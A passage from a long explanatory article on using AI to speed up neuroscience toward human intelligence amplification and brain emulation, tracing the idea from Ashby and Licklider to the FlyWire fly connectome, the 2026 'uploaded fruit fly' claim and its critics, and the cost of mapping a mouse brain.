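# AI as a tool for human enhancement and brain emulation

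## What it means to amplify human intelligence, and how AI is supposed to help

Intelligence amplification means using tools, interfaces or changes to the brain to raise what people can think through or achieve, while keeping them in charge. It has long been a rival approach to autonomous artificial intelligence, in which a machine does the thinking and hands over a result. A statistician amplifies her intelligence when she explores data with a program and changes her question as she sees the graphs. Her employer might instead give the question to an autonomous system that returns a finished report. The same software could be used either way, so the distinction depends less on the machine than on who sets the goals and judges the results.

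Human enhancement is a related term that covers only raising a person's capacities above their healthy level. An implant that let a healthy person dictate at twice the speed of talking would count, but one that restores a paralysed patient's speech does not.

Some researchers now want to use AI to speed up neuroscience. They argue that machine learning could advance the field enough to yield better brain-computer interfaces (devices that record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer), more intelligent people and, eventually, brains that run on computers. AI would then amplify human capacities instead of replacing them. The hope of amplifying human intelligence with machines dates from the 1950s, and its early advocates disagreed about where the extra intelligence would be located.

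### From Ashby's amplifier to Vinge's singularity

The term goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) started from the distribution of IQ scores, in which few people were above 150 and nobody was above 200. He concluded that waiting for a genius to solve society's problems was a poor plan. He thought the Romans must have made a similar mistake when they considered breeding stronger slaves, since the real gain in physical power came from steam. A workman of Ashby's day commanded a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give a thinker an IQ of a million. IQ scores rank people against one another, so multiplying them has no clear meaning,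 but the comparison with physical power is still worth taking seriously.

Ashby argued that intelligence lies in selection, because producing candidate answers is easy and choosing among them is hard. He took a short trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each one of 50 possible characters, and worked out that about 73 binary digits would encode it. By his calculation, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second, along with every wrong variant. A mathematician selects the right one. Selection can also happen in two stages, with a small choice setting off a much larger one. If a man chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, he makes a selection of one bit. His secretary then has to find that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000). Ashby proposed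 to do the same with an economy. The designer names the conditions he wants, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, and couples the economy to a machine that rejects one state after another until those conditions hold.

Once someone has stated the goal, Ashby wrote, the process runs automatically as far as the designer is concerned. The original intelligence amplifier was therefore a separate problem-solving machine that left human minds unchanged. In present usage, that is closer to autonomous AI than to amplification.

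*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had logged his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting data. He once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. It took several hours of calculation to put the results into a common form, and then only a few seconds to see what he needed.

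The evidence was one man's diary, as Licklider admitted, but it suggests a useful calculation. If a machine speeds up a share *p* of some work by a factor *s*, the whole job goes faster by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. With *p* at 0.85 and an infinitely fast machine, Licklider could have worked at most 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15 per cent would have taken as long as ever. At a clerical share of 30 per cent the ceiling drops to 1.4. The same arithmetic applies to a neuroscience laboratory that automates its image analysis and still has to wait for its microscopes. The formula does assume a fixed list of tasks, and here Licklider had a good reply. He had been choosing his problems, to an embarrassing degree, by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a faster clerk would also have changed what he attempted.

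Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do significant military problem-solving by themselves from about 1980. By that estimate, there would be perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

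Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart asked what the computer would amplify. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats a trained person and his language, methods and artifacts as a single system. In one example, an architect at a screen draws an excavation into a hillside, moves walls, and has the computer check whether glare from a window will blind drivers on the road above. The architect can keep track of a more complicated building, though he is no cleverer than before. Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he had no plan to make anyone more intelligent. He accepted it after concluding that intelligence lies in how simple processes fit together, so the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person and tools. To show how much depends on simple tools, he also tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slow,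 large and tiring for the arm. He wondered what records, commerce and government would have looked like in a civilisation that had nothing better.

Engelbart recommended pursuing the quickest gains first and using the improved thinking to achieve the next ones, a feedback loop that enthusiasts for AI in science now hope for on a larger scale. He also thought intelligence was probably not what limited a person's intellectual effectiveness. If he was right, better tools can make people much more effective without changing their brains. Those who want to change the brain itself have to believe that intelligence becomes the limit at some point.

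In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the aim had grown from better problem-solving to superhuman intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four ways it might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks might "wake up" together with their users; interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and programs, to find out what the combination could do. He did not want less AI research, because he expected results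 in either field to help the other.

Vinge's reasoning works better for workstations than for implants. A screen reaches the mind through the eyes, which evolution has already connected to the brain. Designers of a device that writes signals into the cortex need some account of what those signals mean, which is close to the self-knowledge that Vinge hoped amplification could do without. Much of the later argument is about whether AI can supply that knowledge.

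### The routes to a more capable mind

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual modern list of five pathways to superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* shows them in a diagram. One pathway is artificial intelligence, and the other four start from human beings.

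Biological enhancement changes the brain's own tissue or the genes that build it. It includes drugs and training, but the larger hopes are for reprogenetics, choosing or editing the genes of embryos to raise the intelligence of future people. (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has since surveyed a much longer list of methods.) One drawback is that a child from a selected embryo needs about two decades to become a scientist.

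A brain-computer interface adds a channel to the brain without changing the brain's design. Bostrom thought this route unlikely to produce superintelligence. Healthy people have little reason to accept the risks of surgery, and the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can make sense of it. A wider channel would therefore help little unless the brain's processing improved too. The bandwidth objection is weaker for implants that would take over some of that processing, but those require far more knowledge of how the brain represents things.

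Networks of people and tools extend Engelbart and Licklider's approach to amplifying intelligence from the individual to laboratories, markets and the internet. They require no surgery, but the gain belongs to the group, and a member who leaves the network may lose it.

Whole brain emulation is the most radical of the four. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's components and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. In principle, it could run faster than a biological brain, and its owner could copy it. Emulation also fits the definition of amplification poorly. If a laboratory scans a dead woman's brain and runs an emulation of it, it is hard to say whether the laboratory has amplified her or created somebody else, and "the person still in charge" could mean the emulation, its operator or neither.

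Bostrom himself did not present enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with machines. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article for general readers published in The Conversation the same year, he wrote that machines have far higher ultimate limits than any biological cortex, and that smarter humans would be overtaken sooner because they would make faster progress in computer science. He still found it attractive to enhance human cognition first, because more competent people would then build and oversee the machines. That benefit seemed to him worth being overtaken sooner.

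### Neurons, spikes and trained networks

The human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. A neuron receives signals mostly on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. The signal it sends is a spike, an electrical pulse of about a thousandth of a second, which the neuron fires at full size or not at all. The axon ends at synapses, junctions with other cells. At most synapses, a spike triggers the release of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the kind of synapse. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns in these changes.

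An artificial neural network borrows the vocabulary and not a great deal else. Each of its units takes in numbers *x*₁ to *xₙ* from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ* + *b*).

Before training, the network's weights are random and its output is worthless. Training compares the output with a known right answer and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, often millions, the network gives good answers on cases that were not in its training data. The rule it follows is implicit in the weights rather than written down by anyone, and working it out can be a research project.

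This procedure suits several jobs in neuroscience. One is segmentation, the automatic division of a brain image into separate neurons. People trace the outlines of neurons by hand in a sample of microscope images, and a network learns from the tracings to outline neurons in images that nobody has traced. The network wrongly joins some neurons and wrongly splits others, and finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading. Another job is decoding. A decoder is a trained model that turns recorded brain activity into words, movements or commands, and it learns from stretches of brain activity paired with what the person was trying to say or do. Developers can also train one large network, called a foundation model, on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks.

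All of these depend on examples. A laboratory with many images and patient annotators can train a good network, but if nobody can measure a quantity, there are no examples to learn from.

### What emulation would require

In the emulation procedure described by The Conversation article, a laboratory freezes a brain or vitrifies it (cools it to a glass-like state), cuts it into thin slices and passes the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software extracts the map of connections. Programmers combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a powerful computer runs the combined model. Bostrom thought this required very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". One problem he expected was that an imperfect version of the technique would come first and produce a distorted, roughly human mind. Another was that, even before then,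 partial findings would probably end up in AI designs that borrow from the brain without copying any particular person's.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) is the longer treatment, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a workshop of specialists. They divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model. The main unknown was how much detail the model must contain. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible levels of detail. Models of brain regions are among the coarsest, followed by networks of spiking neurons, the electrical state of each part of each cell, the cell's metabolism and proteins, and finally quantum effects. Each finer level multiplies the data and computing required. In an informal poll, most participants placed the necessary level somewhere between spiking networks and metabolism.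 This informed guess covers a wide range, in which modeling a synapse might take anything from a few numbers to a small chemistry model.

The evidence is easier to follow when the problem is divided into recording brain activity, mapping the brain's wiring and modelling both, as it is in the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

Recording means finding out which neurons fire, and when, while an animal is doing something. Researchers insert electrodes, or they give neurons a protein that brightens when the cell is active and watch through a microscope. Ideally, they would record every neuron at once, fast enough to detect individual spikes. In practice, there is a trade-off between how many cells a method covers, how fast it follows them and how deep in the tissue it can reach.

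Mapping a brain, or a piece of one, produces a connectome, which is a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. Because synapses are so small, this usually requires imaging very thin slices of dead tissue with an electron microscope, then segmenting the images and proofreading the results. A connectome gives only indirect clues to how strongly a synapse acts, and it doesn't show the circuit's activity when the animal was alive.

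Modelling has to bridge that gap. The modeller writes equations for the neurons, takes the connections from the map, and adjusts the unknown connection strengths until the model's activity matches the recordings. With too few recordings, many sets of strengths fit equally well, so a model can reproduce the data it was fitted to and still be wrong elsewhere.

Writers sometimes use "simulation", "digital twin" and "emulation" interchangeably, though the terms differ in meaning. A simulation is any computer model that runs a system forward in time. It may use average values to represent a typical piece of cortex, and so correspond to no individual animal. A digital twin is a model trained to predict how a particular brain, or part of one, responds; it need not copy the brain's mechanism. An emulation must reproduce the brain's behaviour by having the right parts in the right causal relations.

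Suppose a laboratory records from a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watches films, and trains a network to predict the responses to new films almost perfectly. The network is an excellent digital twin, but it may contain nothing that corresponds to a particular type of neuron. If so, there is no particular reason to expect its predictions to hold after an experimenter destroys those neurons in the real mouse. An emulation would contain them, so one could delete them and expect the same change as in the mouse. The twin might be enough for designing a visual prosthesis, but it would not be enough for continuing a mind on a computer, at least as Sandberg and Bostrom conceive of it.

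### The argument in five premises

The claims that make up the case for AI as a tool of human enhancement are numbered below. Few advocates state all of them in one place, but the conclusion depends on each one.

1. AI speeds up tasks in neuroscience. The cases that bear on this are the fruit fly brain, which researchers mapped with the help of machine learning, the models that predict brain activity, and the AI agents that carry out research themselves.
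2. Those tasks are what holds the field back. This is Licklider's 85 per cent again, applied to a whole science. The cost of mapping a mouse brain is the main test, because one can see which steps the money goes on, and the AI agents provide a second.
3. Faster neuroscience yields interfaces, enhancement or emulation. Speech implants, and the plans to offer implants to healthy users, test this for interfaces. The simulated fly and the digital twins test it for emulation. For enhancement through genes the evidence comes with the proposal to enhance people before superintelligence.
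4. These arrive early enough to matter. For most advocates that means before superintelligence, or soon enough to help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The same proposal to enhance people first stands or falls on this timing.
5. The resulting minds are safe enough to want. Here the case is the danger that a more capable mind, enhanced or emulated, might itself pose.

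The argument depends on all five premises, so it is more fragile than any single premise suggests. Hypothetically, someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, would have to give the conclusion about 33 per cent. But the third premise contains an "or", so if interfaces succeeded and emulation did not, an advocate could still defend a narrower conclusion. The later premises would have to be assessed separately for each route, because an implant, a gifted child and an emulation would arrive at very different times and carry different risks.

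AI can also amplify people without any neuroscience, if they work with it as Licklider wanted to work with his computer. Studies of people working with AI test whether the two together do better than the AI alone. If they do, AI can amplify people considerably without any change to the brain. If the person adds nothing, or mostly approves what the system proposes, then the person is no longer in charge, and the claim that AI amplifies people would have to rest on the slower biological routes.

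## The fruit fly brain, mapped with machine learning and simulated

The best evidence that AI speeds up neuroscience comes from research on the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly, and on the same day a partly overlapping group published a simulation of the fly's brain based on that map. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected the simulation to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. Machine learning did most of the tracing for the map but contributed much less to the simulation. Eon's announcement went well beyond what the map or the simulation had shown.

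### Slicing the tissue and tracing the neurons

Like any connectome, the fly's began with thin sections of preserved tissue, usually tens of nanometres thick (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). The sections are imaged with an electron microscope because an ordinary light microscope cannot separate the finest branches of a fly's neurons. Software aligns the images to form a single three-dimensional volume made up of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. A typical voxel is about 15 nanometres across (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*). FlyWire did not have to section or image a brain itself, because another group had already imaged the brain of an adult female fly and released the images publicly.

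A section of brain tissue looks like a crowd of grey blobs with dark outlines. The blobs are neurons in cross-section and the outlines are their membranes. Segmentation has to establish which blob in one section continues as which blob in the next. FlyWire did this with convolutional networks, which scan an image through a small moving window, as *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* notes. A common version of the method has four steps:

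1. The network trains on a few small blocks of tissue in which people have coloured in every neuron.
2. The network takes in the image around each voxel and estimates the probability that the voxel belongs to the same cell as its neighbour. The estimate should be close to 1 inside a neuron and close to 0 across a membrane.
3. A second program gathers voxels with high probabilities between them into fragments, most of them much smaller than a neuron.
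4. Where two fragments touch, the program averages the probabilities over the area of contact. It joins the pair if the average exceeds a threshold, and carries on with larger and larger fragments until no pair qualifies.

These steps don't use any information about what a whole neuron looks like, which explains the typical mistakes. If a membrane is faint, or the knife cut it at a slant, the program may join two neurons into one, a false merge. If a branch becomes very thin, or a section is damaged, the program may stop partway along a neuron, leaving a false split. A lower threshold gives fewer splits but more merges, and a higher one does the reverse. Merges tend to do more damage because each neuron gains all of the other's synapses, while a neuron that loses a twig loses only the synapses on that twig.

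Even an excellent program will make many of these errors, because there is so much to trace. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the main FlyWire paper, measured about 149 metres of neuron in a brain smaller than a poppy seed. If the sections are 40 nanometres thick, the branches cross between sections a few billion times. A program that failed to follow a branch at one in a million crossings would leave a few thousand breaks.

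### Thirty-three years of corrections

People find many of these errors by looking at the shape of the whole neuron, which the program ignores. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes how proofreaders did this for the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. They began with the large false merges. They checked each supposed neuron for an odd shape, such as two trunks, and marked points that ought to lie on separate cells. The software then divided the object again while they watched. Afterwards they joined the largest loose pieces into neurons, partly on the software's suggestions and partly on their own judgement.

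In FlyWire, research groups around the world first corrected the neurons they were studying. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge then corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the proofreading took around 33 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 66,000 hours, or just under half an hour per neuron. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein et al., 2024) thanks FlyWire's annotators for more than 1.3 million edits.

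The map seems to be accurate where it is complete. When proofreaders went over 826 neurons a second time, the old and new versions agreed to 99.2 per cent by volume, on a score that penalises both missing and surplus pieces. But only around 42 per cent of the about 130 million synapses the software detected appear in the map as links between two identified neurons. Most of the others lack a receiving neuron, because the receiving side usually sits on a thin branch that nobody has reattached. The gaps matter less for strong connections, which consist of many separate synapses and so still appear in the map when half of those are missing. Strong connections in FlyWire also largely agree with those in the hemibrain. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected in their own analyses only if they share at least five synapses.

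Nobody has mapped an adult fly brain by hand, so the labour that automation saved has to be estimated. If a trained person can follow a neuron through the images at a fifth of a millimetre an hour, tracing all 149 metres once would take about 370 person-years. Marking 130 million synapses at ten seconds each would take another 180, bringing the total to about 550 person-years, some 17 times what FlyWire spent. A comparison of costs gives a larger saving. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, against roughly $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. Multiplying FlyWire's 33 person-years by that ratio of 165 gives more than 5,000, although part of the fall in cost came from faster microscopes. It seems safe to say that automation saved hundreds of person-years, and it may have saved thousands.

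Mapping has continued to require human work. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which describes a later map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, reports that 29 expert proofreaders worked for three years, an estimated 44 person-years. Newer software such as PATHFINDER is meant to reduce this labour, which affects the price of larger maps far more.

### A brain made of simple units

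Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into something that runs. Philip Shiu was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley at the time and is now head of engineering at Eon. The model contains 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of FlyWire, all of the same very simple kind. Each one has a voltage *v* that rises with input and leaks back towards its resting value *V*:

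d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

Here *g* is the input still acting on the neuron, which fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage follows with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts. If *v* reaches −45, the neuron fires a spike, drops back to −52 and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches the neurons downstream after 1.8 milliseconds and changes *g* in each of them by

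*w* = ± 0.275 mV × (number of synapses between the two neurons).

Neuroscientists call this a leaky integrate-and-fire model. Solving its equations shows that one spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 16 per cent of *w*, so a resting neuron needs input from about 160 synapses at once to rise the 7 millivolts to its threshold. Connections in the fly brain typically have fewer than ten synapses, so a neuron in the model usually fires only when many of its inputs arrive close together.

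Each neuron's plus or minus sign came from machine learning. Eckstein and colleagues had trained a network to predict from an image of a synapse which of six neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between neurons) it releases. Shiu and colleagues gave a neuron a minus sign if most of its synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, which they took to be inhibitory, and a plus sign otherwise. Glutamate can also excite neurons in the fly. When the team assumed it always does, the model no longer reproduced how bitter tastes suppress feeding.

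The 0.275 was the only number the team adjusted to fit. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron of one feeding muscle fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum. They took everything else from the map or from earlier measurements, and didn't train the model on any behaviour. Raising or lowering the number by 30 per cent reduced accuracy by only a few points, so the results do not depend on precise tuning.

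### What the 95 per cent measures

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired. This alone proves little, because they had used the same response to set the model's free parameter. But when they randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired robustly in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the correct wiring. In the model, MN9 also fired more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way a fly bends its proboscis towards food.

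The figure of 95 per cent comes from a larger test. The team had genetic lines of flies in which red light switches on one known type of neuron, a technique called optogenetics, and could find 106 of these types in the map. For each type, they tested whether stimulating it in the model made MN9 fire at all, and whether shining the light on real flies made the proboscis lift. The model predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. So 101 of the 106 predictions were right, or 95 per cent.

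Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, however, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model found 10 of the 14 with one false alarm, which is more informative because guessing would hardly ever do as well. Across all 164 predictions the team could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. Without the 106 from the light test, the figure is 84 per cent. These scores cover particular questions about particular neurons, mostly with yes-or-no answers, and do not measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

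Some of the individual predictions are more impressive than the averages. Researchers had thought that Ir94e neurons, a little-understood group of taste neurons, attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9. When the team activated them in live flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water, as the model had predicted. Water and sugar also share much of one pathway. The team silenced six neurons that the model had predicted were necessary for the response to water, and for five of them, silencing reduced the response.

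The team also tested the model on grooming to see whether it worked outside feeding. Touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activate a small, known circuit that makes the fly wipe its antennae with its forelegs. The model identified the members of this circuit from its inputs and outputs alone. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell in the circuit, with 103 and 78 synapses, but only the first group activated it strongly in the model. This difference could not have been read off the map, and recordings from real flies showed the same. Shiu and colleagues suspect that three inhibitory neurons cancel out the second group's effect, but have not tested this in a fly.

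So the wiring, combined with rough estimates of whether each connection excites or inhibits, carries a good deal of information about what a circuit does. That was far from obvious before 2024. But the tests covered only short paths from a sense organ to a movement, and the team warns that the model's firing rates are probably wrong.

### The fly with a virtual body

On 8 March 2026 Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the thread, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and called it a real uploaded animal. His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross had already released a video of a fly walking through a sandpit, stopping to clean itself and eating a piece of banana, next to a display of flickering neurons. Wissner-Gross wrote that moving on to a mouse was now a question "of scale,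 not of kind", according to the technology news site Futurism.

The 91 per cent figure is the same as the score for the 164 predictions from 2024, when the model had no body. Futurism repeated the 95 per cent figure as if it described a simulated fly's movements. Neither the announcement nor the later technical account contains a measurement of how the embodied fly's behaviour compares with a real fly's.

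Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), came out two days after the announcement and was much more careful. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the 2024 model, and activity spreads through the connectome. The program then passes signals from a few descending neurons (cells that carry commands from the brain to the body) to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses. Eon's contribution was to connect the brain model, the body and a separate model of the visual system, all of which came from published work.

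| Behaviour | What the connectome model supplied | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in one type of descending neuron, which sets forward speed | The gait and all leg movements, from NeuroMechFly controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two types of descending neuron | A hand-chosen rule for how far a given signal turns the fly |
| Grooming | A path from the antennal touch neurons to the grooming command | The virtual dust, and the movement of the forelegs |
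| Feeding | A path from the sugar sensors to MN9 | The food, and the mechanics of the body |
| Seeing | Almost nothing that affects behaviour | Activity from the separate visual model, which Eon itself calls somewhat "decorative" |

The connectome therefore only turned a few sensory signals into a choice among a few behaviours. It did not control where the six legs stepped. In a real fly, the nerve cord does that. It is the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, has about 15,000 neurons, and is missing from both FlyWire's map and Eon's simulation. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a similar demonstration without a connectome.

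Other critics worried that the body could hide flaws in the brain model. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) points out that if the body already contains a stable gait, it can turn noisy or badly timed commands into convincing steps. Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants to see whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, for instance in the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. Kenneth Hayworth, the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and one of Eon's own advisers, also objected. He said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

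Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team responded by connecting a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, to find a way for the worm's motor neurons to drive the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked, and they named the result a "digital sphinx". In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who works on connectome models at the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to NeuroMechFly the way Eon did.

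The sphinx is a good warning, but its set-up is not quite the same as Eon's. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon's own account describes hand-chosen links to controllers that had learned to imitate walking. A more direct test would be to rerun the demonstration with only the connections in Eon's brain model shuffled. Judging by the shuffled simulations of 2024, that fly would probably fail to eat, because the sugar signal would no longer reach MN9. If so, the connectome contributes something that a random network would not. But the 2024 paper had already shown this without a body, and the video adds little evidence.

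Shiu agreed in The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy, and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Even "digital twin" is generous, since nobody can check the simulation's responses against those of the particular fly that supplied the map. Andregg told The Verge that there are levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replies that every model with some real anatomy would then be a partial upload, including the one Shiu published in 2024. That objection seems right. This fly has only a handful of behaviours, and the body software supplies most of their movements.

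### What the wiring diagram leaves out

The wrong predictions in the 2024 study help show what the model is missing. Flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding, but in the model it had no effect on feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can spread beyond a single synapse. When they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in only those cells, feeding was impaired just as it is when the cells are silenced. The connectome shows Usnea's synapses but not its neuropeptide signalling. Neuropeptides are a type of neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Dopamine and serotonin often act this way too, but the model treats them as ordinary excitation.

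The model also failed to predict the effect of activating Phantom, a cell type that inhibits a neuron that itself inhibits the feeding pathway. In a fly, activating Phantom probably lifts that inhibition, but every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so there is no inhibition to lift. Fixing this would require measuring how active each type of neuron is at rest.

Synaptic strength is a more general problem. In the model, every synapse has the same effect, so 20 synapses count for exactly twice as much as 10. A real synapse's effect depends on how much transmitter it releases and which receptors the transmitter reaches, and electron microscopy shows very little of this. The resolution of FlyWire's images is also too low to show electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one neuron to another.

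Hunger and recent mating alter how a fly responds to the same taste, but Eon says its simulated fly mostly lacks such internal states. The model also has no rule for strengthening or weakening connections with experience, and Andregg acknowledged that his fly cannot form long-term memories.

Some of these gaps are harder to close than others. More scanning can fill in the missing nerve cord, and *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* already covers brain and cord together. Better segmentation will not reveal synaptic strengths or resting activity, though machine learning might recover some of them indirectly. Neuroscientists already knew the transmitters of many neurons, so they could train a network to identify neurotransmitters from black-and-white images of synapses, which few people would have expected to work. Doing the same for synaptic strength would require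 a large set of synapses that had been both imaged and measured in action. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe data that combine structure and activity from the same individual as exceptionally rare. Another approach starts with activity rather than structure, and trains models on recordings of it.

### The worm that still does not run

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much these gaps can matter. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986 after tracing it by hand. At $16,500 per neuron, the tracing comes to about $5 million. If an emulation required little more than a map, a digital worm should have followed decades ago, because any modern laptop could run one.

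Schons concedes to sceptics that there is still no convincing digital worm. In the 2010s, OpenWorm combined the worm's wiring with models of its ion channels and body, and a newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, lets the simulated worm move in response to its surroundings. Schons describes the simulated behaviour as limited in range and often inaccurate, though he finds both projects remarkable given their small budgets. Low funding probably explains only some of the delay. The worm is also the animal in which the gap between wiring and activity is best documented. Shiu and colleagues note that when researchers stimulated single neurons in the worm and watched the signals spread, the anatomy alone predicted the result poorly, partly because so much signalling takes place outside synapses.

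A fly model with one free parameter gets 91 per cent of its test questions right, while no one has successfully simulated the worm, which has less than one four-hundredth as many neurons. This is partly because the tests differ. Researchers judge a worm model by whether it crawls, turns and learns like a worm. Shiu and colleagues tested whether particular fly neurons take part in two well-studied reflexes, which they had chosen because the map contains the relevant inputs and outputs. No fly model has yet done well on the harder test of behaving like a fly. The fly's feeding circuit may also rely more on ordinary synapses than most of the worm's nervous system does.

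Results from the worm are also discouraging about the obvious remedy, which is to record more activity. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, compared with about 1 per cent of the fly's. If recordings of half the neurons and a complete wiring map have not been enough to emulate the worm's 302 neurons, the fly is likely to need measurements that no one can make yet. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual worms, fish and flies, to find out which details an emulation can do without. Machine learning can analyse the results, but the experiments are slow, and researchers still have to keep neurons alive on electrodes long enough to measure them.

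## The cost of mapping and simulating a mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly brain, and nobody has mapped a whole one. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds medical research, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading. In January 2026 Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* claimed that about $100 million and five years could be enough. Its author, who had also worked on the State of Brain Emulation Report, considered brain emulation absurd at the earlier price but has since been persuaded.

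The estimated price fell by a factor of between 70 and 200 in under three years, but the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Wellcome priced methods that laboratories were already using, while the new figure is a forecast about three newer methods, which nobody has yet used to map more than a tiny part of a mouse brain. If the new price is real and AI caused the fall, the fall would be strong evidence that AI has removed what was holding the field back.

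### What the billions were for

*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) breaks the Wellcome estimate down further. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce roughly 500 petabytes of images. Aligning and segmenting the images would cost $400 million a year for two years, which Asimov Press leaves out. Proofreading would then take another 7 to 15 years. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops cheaper ways to map brains, puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total cost. His figures imply between about 87 and 95 per cent.

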